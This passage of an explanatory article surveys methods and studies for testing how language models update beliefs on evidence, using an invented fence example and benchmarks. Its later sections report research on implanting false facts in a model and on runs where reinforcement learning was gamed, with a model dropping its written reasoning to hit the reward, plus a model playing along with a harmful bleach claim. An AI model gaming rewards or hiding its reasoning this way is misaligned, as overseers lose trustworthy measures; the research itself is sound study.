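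Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs shifted meaningfully while the models reasoned about a case, so the tester should use the same reasoning setting for the prior and the posterior. A passage also gives the model more to reason about, which is another reason to compare that run with one that uses an irrelevant passage.

#### Token probabilities

Some models and services also report the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The tester can then compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the answer. This avoids rounding to whole percentages and needs only one call per prompt.

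But a token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token, which also depends on the phrasing and on what else the model might say. Nutter and colleagues had this problem when "real" and "fictional" together received only a few percent of the probability for the next word. Token probabilities are also a poor measure of belief when the model reasons before answering. Its final answer often copies a number from its own draft, so that number's token is almost certain however unsure the model is about the claim. Jhang had to exclude such tokens from an analysis of token probabilities.

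*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found a further weakness in token probabilities, which did not reliably change with how reliable a passage seemed. The study varied this by, for example, attributing a passage to a reputable source or an anonymous post. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o stated higher confidence after the passages that seemed more reliable, and confidence estimated from repeated answers also rose.

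#### Choices of action

The third method is to give the model a decision whose best answer depends on the claim's probability. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* builds such decisions from a threshold probability, p\*. In one version, the model can pay 100 to avoid losing 100/p\* if an event happens. Paying is worthwhile when the event's probability is above p\*.

With a threshold of 25 percent, the possible loss is 400. Someone who correctly gives the Tesbrok claim a 20 percent probability expects to lose 80 and should not pay 100, while someone who gives it 35 percent expects to lose 140 and should. With a threshold of 40 percent, the possible loss is 250 and neither should pay. One decision therefore shows only whether a belief is above or below the threshold. To estimate the belief more closely, the tester can repeat the question with thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and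 40 percent and see where the model stops paying.

A model can also hold a better belief than its choices suggest. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model recommends one of three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. A version of Gemma-2 9B trained on users' true preferences agreed with an ideal Bayesian's recommendation 69 percent of the time. The researchers then decoded the model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations, applied the ideal decision rule to them, and found that they contained more information than the model's recommendations used.

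A model's stated probability can leave out information that its choices contain. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to detect this. The method takes all the cases where a model gives the same probability and splits them by what the model chose to do. If the claim is true more often in one group than in the other, the choices contain information that the stated probability leaves out.

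Different framings of the same decision can also give different results. Smolin and Wilder compared instructions to act above a given probability, instructions about the costs of errors, and bets with equivalent odds. Some weaker models seemed to use the same underlying belief in each framing but convert it into decisions on inconsistent scales. The tester can partly avoid this problem by comparing a model's choices before and after the evidence under the same framing.

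For most tests, it makes sense to use the model's stated probability as the main measure and to check its decisions in a sample of cases. If the stated probability falls from 50 to 20 percent but the model's choices stay the same at every threshold, the evidence affected only what the model says.

### Calculating the evidence weight

The fence example also works with a witness in place of the gauge. The builders' coin toss gives the Tesbrok claim a base rate of 50 percent. A witness who is right 80 percent of the time reports that the Tesbrok fence is shorter. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so the correct probability for the claim is 20 percent.

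Suppose the model gives these average answers in separate calls:

| Passage | Answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| Contrary report | 35% | −0.62 |
| Supporting report | 60% | +0.41 |
| Irrelevant text | 47% | −0.12 |

The contrary report should have changed the log-odds by ln(1/4), which is −1.39. They changed by −0.62, so the evidence weight is

w = −0.62 / −1.39 = 0.45

But irrelevant text alone lowered the log-odds by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves the part of the change that came from the report:

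corrected w = (−0.62 + 0.12) / −1.39 = 0.36

So about a fifth of the apparent update had nothing to do with the evidence.

The correction matters even more when the tester compares contrary and supporting reports. Without it, the supporting report has a weight of 0.29, so the model seems much more responsive to contrary evidence. With it, the supporting report has a weight of 0.38, almost the same as the contrary one. The model became a little more doubtful after reading any text, which increased the contrary update and reduced the supporting one.

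If the two reports are equally strong, the tester can also calculate the weight from their difference:

w = (log-odds after supporting − log-odds after contrary) / (2 × 1.39)

This gives 0.37, and any shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. The irrelevant passage still shows how large that shift was.

Subtracting the control assumes that irrelevant text and evidence have separate effects that add up in log-odds, which may not be true. An irrelevant passage may make the model's answers more cautious than a clear report would, and the subtraction would then remove too much. The tester should therefore publish both weights, 0.45 and 0.36, and say which is the main result.

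#### The starting point

The evidence weight measures only the change in the model's odds. A model that wrongly starts at 40 percent and falls to 14 percent has a weight of 1, because its odds fell by a factor of four. Its final answer is still wrong, since the rules imply 20 percent. The tester needs to check the prior separately to see whether an error came from the starting point or from the update.

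#### Averages and repeats

Averaging the answers before or after converting them to log-odds can change the result a lot. If two runs give 5 and 65 percent, their average is 35 percent and the uncorrected weight is 0.45. If the tester converts both answers to log-odds and then averages them, the result is equivalent to 24 percent and the weight is 0.84. The first method describes the average answer users would get, and the second describes the average update. Either method is defensible, but the tester has to choose one before seeing the results. When the runs differ this much, it is also worth checking the individual answers.

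If single answers to the fence question have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the tester needs about 50 calls with each passage to get the standard error of the corrected weight down to 0.05. These calls show how the model handles one claim. To draw conclusions about other claims, the tester needs more items, and paraphrases of the same claim don't count as independent items. The margin of error should reflect how much the results vary between items.

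### Evidence with a known direction

In most real situations, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio, but people can often agree on whether a sentence makes a claim more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained. News of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely, but it is hard to say by how much.

Jhang tested models on everyday scenes from an existing dataset. Each item had an image caption, a hypothesis about the scene, one sentence that strengthened the hypothesis and one that weakened it. The models gave their priors and posteriors in separate calls. Half of the posterior prompts introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned", and the other half with "Someone said that". The main tests covered 15 combinations of model, settings and way of running the model, with 23,400 planned answers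 in total.

The measure was the average movement in the expected direction. If p₊ is the probability after the strengthening sentence, p₋ is the probability after the weakening one and p₀ is the prior,

movement = [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] / 2 = (p₊ − p₋) / 2

The prior cancels out, so an error in measuring it doesn't affect the result.

When the prompt stated the new information directly, the models' probabilities moved by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points across the 15 configurations. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, raised its probability by 25.9 points after a strengthening sentence and lowered it by 24.7 after a weakening one.

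The "Someone said that" wording reduced movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations. The other two, which used GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear effect. A smaller update is reasonable, since an unnamed person may be wrong. But the share of updates in the wrong direction also increased, from 9.2 to 11.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3 to 22.1 percent for OLMo-2. So the models did more than discount the same evidence by a fixed amount.

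Prior knowledge could have affected the size of the movement. The models need common sense to see what a festival has to do with wet ground. The dataset has also been public since 2020, so some models may have been trained on the items and their labels. Prior knowledge is less likely to explain the difference between the two wordings, because the scene, hypothesis and new information were the same in both.

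Jhang makes no claim about how large the updates should have been. The dataset's annotators recorded only directions, so a movement of 29 points is not necessarily better than one of 16. The direction labels are also imperfect. When Jhang judged 20 separate items without seeing the labels, 17 judgments matched the labels, two were "no effect" and one was the opposite direction.

A test can measure the direction of an update without relying on common sense. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations about invented things with names such as Kitylu and Atool. The model was first given general rules, then facts, one at a time, that supported a conclusion, defeated it or were irrelevant to it. After each fact, the model had to say whether the conclusion followed and, in one part of the test, whether the fact strengthened or weakened it.

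Nearly all of the nine models handled supporting facts more accurately than defeating ones. Several correctly identified a fact as weakening the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. This was an error because the rules specified when a fact defeats a conclusion, but it might not be one if the test used probabilities. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 lowers a 90 percent belief to 69 percent, which still leaves the claim more likely true than false.

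### When irrelevant text changes the answer

Kim and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence changes appropriately after different kinds of evidence. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions from three public datasets, with several versions of the evidence for each question. The true version came from the dataset. In the conflicting version, every sentence contradicted the original. The irrelevant version was the evidence for a different question in the same dataset.

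These are the average stated confidence and accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Evidence | GPT-3.5 Turbo, confidence | GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy | GPT-4o, confidence | GPT-4o, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| True | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicting | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Conflicting text lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 5 points, but irrelevant text lowered it by 6.4 points, so no update remains after correcting for the effect of irrelevant text. Without that comparison, the 5-point fall would have looked like a response to contrary evidence. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, irrelevant text had more than five times the effect of conflicting text. On the trivia questions, however, conflicting text lowered GPT-4o's confidence slightly more than irrelevant text did.

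The choice of irrelevant text also mattered. When Kim and colleagues took it from an unrelated field, such as arithmetic problems for a science question, confidence and accuracy were closer to their levels without evidence. Text from the same field may look as though it should contain the answer, so it could be more confusing when it doesn't. A tester can use both kinds of control. If they give different results, the one more like the evidence in subject and form is the better comparison.

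This experiment is less suitable as a template for a false-proposition test because the confidence figure refers to whatever answer the model gives, and that answer can change with the evidence. On the arithmetic problems, conflicting text raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence from 74.0 to 93.1 percent while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 percent. The text may well have persuaded the model to confidently give a different, wrong answer, which would be an update, but the average confidence seems to show that contrary evidence strengthened the model's original belief. Asking about the same fixed claim every time avoids this problem.

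Prior knowledge very probably affected the results on science and trivia. GPT-4o answered 94 percent of the trivia questions correctly without any evidence, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the models already knew much of the material. When conflicting text barely changes a model's confidence in an answer it already knew, the model may be failing to respond to evidence, or it may have good reason to reject the text.

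### Comparing updates with the model's own likelihoods

One way to judge the size of an update without an external answer is to check whether it fits the model's other probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) for this purpose.

In one of their examples, the text concerns a speaker's favorite author. The candidates include Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers to read "social observers". For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, the researchers calculate two quantities:

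expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The expected update comes from how likely the model is to write the evidence after reading each author's name. The observed update comes from how likely it is to write each name with and without the evidence. Both are calculated from token probabilities measured in separate runs. If the model follows Bayes' rule, the two updates are equal.

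Suppose the model is four times as likely to write the evidence after "Jane Austen" as after "William Shakespeare". The expected update is ln 4, or 1.39. If the evidence raises the ratio of Austen's probability to Shakespeare's from 1/3 to 2/3, the observed update is ln 2, or 0.69, which is in the expected direction but half the expected size.

The BCC is the correlation between expected and observed updates across all combinations of candidates, evidence and preceding text. The scores that Imran and colleagues list for individual models range from 0.48 to 0.74. Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters. They tested 6,460 combinations on pre-trained models with up to about 15 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models or to chatbots with further training.

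A model can have a high BCC even if its updates are the wrong size. For example, a model that always moves half as far as it should has a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of observed against expected updates, which should be 1 but was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the same models. The two measures don't always improve together. The larger of two GPT-2 models had a higher BCC than the smaller one (0.595 vs. 0.477) but a slightly lower slope.

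Imran and colleagues also tried measuring the average error between the expected and observed updates, but found that this gives uninformative models good scores. A model that assigns every token the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, so its error is also zero, even though it learns nothing from evidence.

The slope resembles the evidence weight, but it compares an update with the strength implied by the model's other answers rather than the actual strength of the evidence. If a model wrongly treats an 80 percent reliable witness as right 99 percent of the time and updates accordingly, its updates are coherent but far too large. Random errors in the expected updates would also flatten the slope, so a slope of 0.4 doesn't prove that a model uses only 40 percent of its evidence.

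This test deliberately relies on prior knowledge, because the model needs some information about Austen to judge how well the evidence fits her. That is acceptable for a test of coherence. But if the training data contains many descriptions of Austen as a social observer, the association raises both the expected and the observed update. The BCC then rises even if the model cannot weigh evidence it has not seen before.

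*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same coefficient to stated beliefs and to beliefs decoded from a model's activations. Filbry and colleagues used a similar measure in the game Twenty Questions, where a model had to identify an animal. They calculated what its beliefs should be from its own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with those calculations for up to ten questions, though the model could still be wrong about the animals.

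### Checking beliefs against a complete list

BeliefTrack, the closed-world benchmark by Xu and colleagues, has a right answer at every turn that is set independently of the model. In one of its two tasks, the model gets a list of possible rules for three numbers, such as "the numbers are in ascending order" or "their sum is greater than 10". It then sees examples that follow or break the hidden rule and must name every rule that still fits. In the other task, the model must name the faults that could explain a set of measurements on an electrical circuit.

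The benchmark separates three kinds of error. A failed stay means the model gives the wrong set after new evidence that should change nothing. A failed update means it doesn't switch to the right set after a correction to earlier evidence. A failed isolation means it is right without irrelevant text but wrong when the prompt includes it.

On the number rules, Qwen3.5-9B had failure rates of 47 percent for staying, 60 percent for updating and 83.7 percent for isolation. The scoring is strict, because an item counts as failed if any of three runs contains the error. If the runs were independent, a 60 percent failure rate would mean the model made the error in about 26 percent of runs. That is still high for a task with a short list of answers and no uncertain evidence.

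The "irrelevant" text in BeliefTrack often promotes a wrong answer, for example with "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is" followed by a rule that the examples have already ruled out. In the witness example, a confident statement would be evidence, and ignoring it would be a mistake. But the examples in BeliefTrack are certain, so no opinion can make an excluded rule possible again. Under the instructions, the model should also change old evidence only after an explicit correction. The isolation score therefore measures resistance to pressure and misleading claims. Measuring the effect of extra length alone requires a different control.

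Prior knowledge should have little effect on these results, because the prompt contains the possible answers and the evidence, and the correct set changes from item to item. A model may recognize the number task, which is based on a famous psychology experiment, and it can use its knowledge of circuits, but it still needs the evidence in the prompt to work out which rules or faults remain.

Training results also suggest that missing knowledge was not the main problem. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the number task, rewarding it for naming the right set. Its failed updates fell from 60 to 8 percent on that task, and from 62.7 to 21.4 percent on the circuit task, which was not part of this training.

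BeliefTrack can't produce an evidence weight, because each hypothesis is either possible or excluded and a model can't report a partial update. The benchmark is better suited to testing whether a model keeps track of evidence over many turns. To measure how much weight a model gives to uncertain evidence, the fence item is the better choice.

### Which conclusions need a right answer

The information a tester needs depends on the conclusion.

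| Conclusion | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Evidence moves the model in the right direction | The direction of each passage |
| Wording or source changes the response | The same evidence in two versions |
| Supporting and contrary evidence get equal weight | Passages of equal strength |
| Updates fit the model's other probabilities | The model's own likelihoods |
| The model reacts too little or too much | The likelihood ratio |
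| The final probability is correct | The prior and the likelihood ratio |

The third row is easy to misinterpret. If a model moves up 15 points after supporting passages and down 25 after contrary ones, the contrary passages may have been stronger. Direction labels can't rule this out. In the fence world, both reports come from the same witness, who is equally reliable either way, so a difference that remains after the control correction reflects how the model treats the evidence.

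Comparisons between models have the same limitation. Suppose one model moves by 16 points and another by 29 on the same items. A tester can tell that the second responds more strongly, but can't tell which one updates better without knowing how large an update the evidence warrants. If it warrants 30 points, the second model is about right and the first moves too little. If it warrants 10, both move too much and the first is closer.

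For evidence about the real world, researchers can sometimes judge a model against the outcomes of many claims instead of a calculated answer, as Igoe and colleagues did with biological hypotheses. This method can show that a model overreacts on average, but it can't give the right answer for a single claim, and it works only if the model doesn't already know the outcomes.

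## How tests on novel statements go wrong

A model can't recall a refutation of a novel false statement, because nobody has written one. But its confidence can still change for reasons other than weighing evidence, and a model that does weigh evidence can still score badly. Suppose a model correctly gives the Tesbrok claim 50 percent after reading the rules and 20 percent after one contrary report. It may have combined the prior with the report's reliability, or it may have noticed a sentence against the claim and picked a low number.

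### Copying

A model that learned nothing about the Tesbrok fence in training has no prior belief that conflicts with a sentence about it. If that sentence is the only relevant one in the prompt, the model's answer shifts in the same direction whether the model updates its belief or just repeats the sentence. Repeating it takes only reading comprehension, which is useful but much easier than updating.

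Two conflicting reports of different reliability can show whether a model weighs the evidence or follows the latest report. Suppose one witness, who is right 80 percent of the time, reports that the Tesbrok fence is the shorter one, and another, who is right 60 percent of the time, reports that it is the taller one. The likelihood ratios for "taller" are 1/4 and 3/2, so the odds go from 1 to 3/8. The correct probability that the fence is the taller one is therefore 27 percent, whichever report comes last.

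| How the model answers | 80% witness last | 60% witness last |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both reports | 27% | 27% |
| Uses only the latest report, at its stated reliability | 20% | 60% |
| Treats the latest report as fact | About 0% | About 100% |
| Counts reports and ignores reliability | 50% | 50% |

When the stronger witness comes last, the first two rows differ by only 7 points, which a tester could easily miss. The reverse order makes the difference obvious. A witness who is wrong 80 percent of the time makes an even clearer test. If this witness reports that the Tesbrok fence is taller, the probability of that claim should fall to 20 percent, but a model that copies the report will raise it.

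If all the sources are equally reliable, a model can score well on a test by copying the latest report. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared simple rules for tracking a fact that changes over time, in a simulation without a language model. When every source had the same reliability, keeping the latest report scored 73.5 and Bayesian updating scored 67.1. When reliability varied, Bayesian updating scored 100 and keeping the latest report scored 74.3.

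Small models show signs of copying. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, built a closed world with two possible states and stated the reliability of every source. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 60 percent of cases when an expert disagreed with it, and in 54 percent when the disagreeing source was no better than chance. Such a source has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the model's answer. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family switched 92 percent of the time in both cases. Changes of style alone did not shift either model's answers, so the models were responding to what the source claimed, and its reliability had little effect. These models are small and old by current standards, and larger ones may do much better.

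A model may favor the first sentence instead of the last. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 tended to favor whatever came first, and that the size of the effect varied at least fivefold between conditions. No fixed correction for position would work, which is another reason to vary the order.

#### Repeated text

Repeating a claim can also sway a model as if the repetition were new evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and events, each attributed to an invented source. When each table appeared once, most models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favored that user's version over the government's, and the repetition changed the probability of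 the answer by 30 percentage points on average.

In another condition, two different social media users agreed, but their shared table appeared only once, with both names in the heading. The answer moved by just 6 points. The models were therefore swayed more by a second copy than by a second source, even though only the second source adds evidence. An instruction to ignore simple repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original preference. The models had to choose between two options without reasoning first, which may have made the effect larger than in ordinary use.

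To check for this in the fence item, the tester can print the same log entry twice and state that the second is a duplicate. The answer should stay at 20 percent. A model that counts the copy as a new reading will drop to 6 percent.

#### Ignoring the report

A model can also make the opposite mistake and discard a report entirely. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic which of two urns a colored chip came from. Another participant drew a chip from the same urn and reported its color, and the model had to estimate how reliable this person was.

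If a share p of the chips match the urn's color and the participant tells the truth with probability q, the report changes the log-odds by

ln { [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] }

The same formula covers a crew member who reads the survey gauge and reports the result. If the gauge is right 80 percent of the time and the crew member is truthful 80 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.68/0.32. A report against the claim should then lower the model's belief in it from 50 to 32 percent, compared with 20 percent for a model that reads the gauge itself. If q, the probability that the crew member is truthful, is 1/2, the report carries no information. If q is 0, the report is as informative as the gauge, but the model should believe the opposite of what the crew member reports.

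Models often set q to exactly one half, and how often depended on how the prompt described the participant. In the most extreme configuration, the model did this in 46 percent of sessions for a participant described as Black and 9 percent for one described as white. When models did assess the report, they gave the Black participant slightly more credit. The usual justification for setting q to one half was that such traits should play no part in the assessment, but doing so also discarded the evidence in the report. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they set q to one half.

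This failure is easy to mistake for a partial update. A model might ignore the report in half of its runs and answer 50 percent, but use it fully in the rest and answer 20 percent. The average, 35 percent, looks as if the model gave the evidence about half its weight every time, but the individual answers form two clusters. The tester can also state the witness's reliability, which Arnold and colleagues deliberately withheld, and leave out personal details unrelated to it.

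#### Following up with more evidence

A copied number and a belief based on evidence can look the same until more evidence arrives. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads in 4 of 8 tosses, or in 32 of 64. Someone who initially considered every possible bias equally likely should give the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads in both cases. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the first estimate should rise to 65 percent and the second only to 55 percent.

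Li and colleagues used this to measure how firmly models held an estimate. They gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 coin tosses, either written out or as totals, then added 16 more tosses and calculated how many new tosses it would take to match the weight each model gave the original evidence. The answer should be 64 in both forms, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for the written-out tosses and from 9 to 151 for the totals. Models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion.

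The problem largely went away when models worked through the numbers. When three of the open-weight models reasoned before answering and wrote down the counts, they weighed the same evidence as 58 to 67 tosses, whether it was given as totals or as written-out tosses. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both forms at close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave the written-out tosses. A tester can also add a second round of evidence to some runs. If the model's first answer is right but its second is far off, it may have repeated a figure from the text without keeping track of the evidence behind it.

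### Unfamiliar material

Weak reasoning can cause a weak update. To use a report about the Tesbrok fence, a model has to keep two strange names apart, connect a height to an invented rule and work out a probability. An error in any of these steps lowers the evidence weight, even if the model has no tendency to stick to its original answer.

MemoReason, a benchmark by Tighidet and colleagues, measures how much worse models perform on unfamiliar text by turning Wikipedia introductions into fictional ones. Each of its 100 documents has twelve questions, and each question has a version for the real text and for ten fictional texts with the same structure. A third of the answers change with the new names and numbers, a third stay the same, and a third of the questions have no answer in the document.

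The drops below are in percentage points. The last column covers only questions whose answers changed and that needed arithmetic, reasoning about time or other inference.

| Model | Accuracy on fictional texts | Drop from real texts, all questions | Drop, reasoning questions with changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.8% | 3.0 | 6.6 |
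| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.7% | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.3% | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 85.9% | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9% | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 75.6% | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 66.4% | 2.8 | 7.8 |

All nine drops in the last column are statistically significant. The largest drop for any kind of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had its error rate rise from 4.3 to 7.7 percent. GPT-OSS-20B's gap was 3.1 points at the low reasoning setting and about 4.4 at the medium and high settings, so more reasoning didn't close it.

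When scores dropped on the fictional texts, the models were rarely giving the real date or name from memory. Only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the real answer. Memory could still have raised scores on the real texts, where a half-remembered fact helps a model check its work. The drop may therefore partly reflect the loss of this help rather than harm from the fictional texts. Either way, a tester who bases expectations on familiar material will expect too much of a model on invented material.

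In another experiment, the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose toward 50 percent, then recovered slightly when nearly everything was fictional. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7 percent on the real texts, 91.9 percent with 80 percent of the details replaced, and 92.3 percent with all of them replaced. Six of the seven models with complete results recovered by 0.42 to 0.87 percentage points, and the seventh stayed about level. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that partly changed texts add a conflict between familiar names and altered facts. This explanation is plausible, but they did not show that such small recoveries are more than chance.

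Outright contradiction of what a model knows seems to lower accuracy more. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 older models on logic problems and told them to reason only from the premises. Average accuracy was 72 percent when the problem agreed with what the models knew and 58 percent when it conflicted, for example in an argument that pigs are birds. On two forms of argument that depend on negation, the gap was over 30 points. The tasks and models differ too much from MemoReason for a direct comparison, but both results support using an invented world rather than the real one with a few facts changed.

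To find out whether a weak update comes from weak reasoning, the tester can ask about the steps separately, in new conversations:

- Which fence did the crew measure, and what height did the gauge show?
- Does a fence of that height meet the sighting rule at North Station?
- How much more likely is this reading if the Tesbrok fence is the shorter one?

If the model gets all of these right and still answers 40 percent when it should answer 20, it is probably giving the evidence too little weight. If it confuses the two fences, the evidence weight is a poor measure of updating. The tester can also replace the invented names with "the left fence" and "the right fence", which are easy to follow and have no facts attached to them. An evidence weight of 0.5 with the invented names and 0.9 with the plain ones suggests that the names are the problem. Dies and colleagues found that strange names can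 also disturb answers on other subjects, so the control questions about well-known truths are still worth asking.

### Playing along

A model can give every expected answer without believing the statement if it treats the prompt as the opening of a story. Similarly, people can easily say what Sherlock Holmes would do next without believing that he exists.

One researcher ran into this problem while trying to make Llama 3.3 70B believe a false claim about honey spoiling. The researcher measured belief in four ways, two with multiple-choice questions and two with free answers. Stating the claim in the system prompt produced low scores on three of the four measures. The researcher then added ten worked examples, each with a false statement in the prompt and an answer consistent with that statement.

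These examples first used common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. They raised the score on open questions considerably but had little effect on one of the multiple-choice measures. The researcher suspected that the model couldn't infer what the examples were meant to demonstrate, and switched to obvious falsehoods, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior. With these, the model scored higher on all four measures than a version fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about the honey claim.

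The Great Wall claim is a poor example, as well as a poor test, because an answer that endorses it could be an honest mistake. Such an answer doesn't clearly show the model that it should accept whatever the prompt states. Nobody believes that Lake Superior is larger than the Pacific, so an answer that agrees can only come from accepting the prompt's statement.

The researcher next dropped the examples and told the model to pretend. It scored 100 percent on all four measures, and at or near 100 percent in two further stress tests. A measure on which a pretending model gets a perfect score can't show that another model believes something. Testers can run the same check by telling the model to pretend in some runs. If the scores are similar to those from the main runs, the test measures whether the model can answer consistently with a text, and testers should say so when they report the results.

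It would help to have a situation in which a model stops pretending to believe a claim. The researcher tried a harmful claim, that undiluted bleach is a good sports drink, with questions from users who were about to drink some. The researcher expected a model trained to avoid harm to drop the pretense, and a model that believed the claim to encourage the users. The results did not match this expectation, possibly because the fine-tuned model had not learned the claim properly. The test is also unreliable because a model may keep role-playing even when a request is harmful. DeepSeek's R1 went along with a harmful request in an invented scenario even though it described the scenario as fictional in its reasoning.

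### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a model to treat any statement in its prompt as its own knowledge. They sorted false facts into four categories by how strongly the model's training counted against them. Three came up earlier: facts that contradict basic knowledge, facts that contradict only specialist knowledge, and events dated after the knowledge cutoff. The fourth is false versions of real events from before the cutoff, such as the wrong mass for the Higgs boson.

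In one experiment, a model was trained on documents generated to take a particular fact for granted, with the fact itself in a special tag in front of each document. After training on many such pairs, the model received new facts in the tag and answered questions that depended on them. One fact was that New York is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and the model was asked roughly how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

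A response counted toward the belief rate only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in the model's reasoning. The unmodified Qwen3-8B nearly always named the prompt as its source when it relied on a fact, so its belief rate on simple questions was 9 percent. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, relied on the fact in about 90 percent of its responses, but at most 20 percent of its responses relied on the fact without naming the prompt.

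For events after the cutoff, the trained models fell short on every evaluation of models fine-tuned on the single fact in question. These facts should have been the easiest to accept, because the model had no memory that contradicted them. Sutradhar and Roger think the model attributed the fact to the prompt because it knew nothing else about the event.

In a test of updating, naming the source is good behavior. A model that gives the Tesbrok claim a 20 percent probability "according to the survey log" has used the evidence and correctly named its source. This counted as a failure in that study only because the aim was to make the model stop distinguishing claims by their source. Testers who use the same scoring would give lower scores to the models that handle novel statements most honestly.

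#### Looking inside the model

Answers alone can't rule out that the model is playing along, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined its internal activations with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that activity in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken".

Just after a false fact in the tag, the unmodified model averaged 0.53 such words per layer, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged about 0.01 after either, which suggests that it no longer represented the false facts as false.

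One reason for caution is that training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so it may have weakened the signal in general. Another is that, before the last stage of training, the count for a particular fact didn't predict whether the model would keep asserting it when a user objected.

The lens is even less informative for novel statements. The unmodified model flagged false facts because they contradicted what it had learned in training. Nothing in its training contradicts the Tesbrok claim, so we would expect a count near zero whether the model accepts the claim, doubts it or is playing along.

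### Training against the measure

In that last stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses with certain properties. They rewarded the model when it relied on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt. These two conditions define the belief rate, so the training directly optimized that measure.

In the experiment described earlier, the unmodified model relied on the fact in 30 percent of responses but usually cited the prompt, so its belief rate was 8 percent. If training only removed the citations, the belief rate would rise to 30 percent, even though the model relied on the fact no more often. Once training has rewarded the model for leaving citations out, a missing citation is much weaker evidence of how the model is treating the fact.

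Some of the unsuccessful runs show how a model can satisfy a reward of this kind. An early version of the reward gave credit to responses that referred to the prompt indirectly. Up to 95 percent of responses followed the fact, but on direct questions 78 to 93 percent of these still cited the prompt. In another run, the model reached a belief rate of 100 percent, but it had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, which left it nowhere to mention the tag.

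Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge the problem and tested the model on kinds of questions not used in training. In one, a user objects twice and the model passes only if it still asserts the fact. The unmodified model passed in 0.6 percent of conversations, the model trained on documents in 47 percent, and the model with the additional rewards in 55 percent. The additional rewards made little difference here, which suggests that most of the change in persistence came from the documents.

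The grader that makes this judgment can also be wrong. It counted one response as belief without citation when the question asked how many years separated the founding of Facebook from the creation of Python "based on this account". The model wrote "as per the given account" in its reasoning before it calculated the answer. Both the question and the response were explicitly conditional on the prompt, so the response hardly shows that the model treated the fact as its own knowledge.

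Developers who train a model on an updating test also need to hold some items out of training, including items with other reliabilities, other layouts and conflicting witnesses. If they reward the model for answering 20 percent after a contrary report, it can learn to give that answer whenever it sees a report of that form.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

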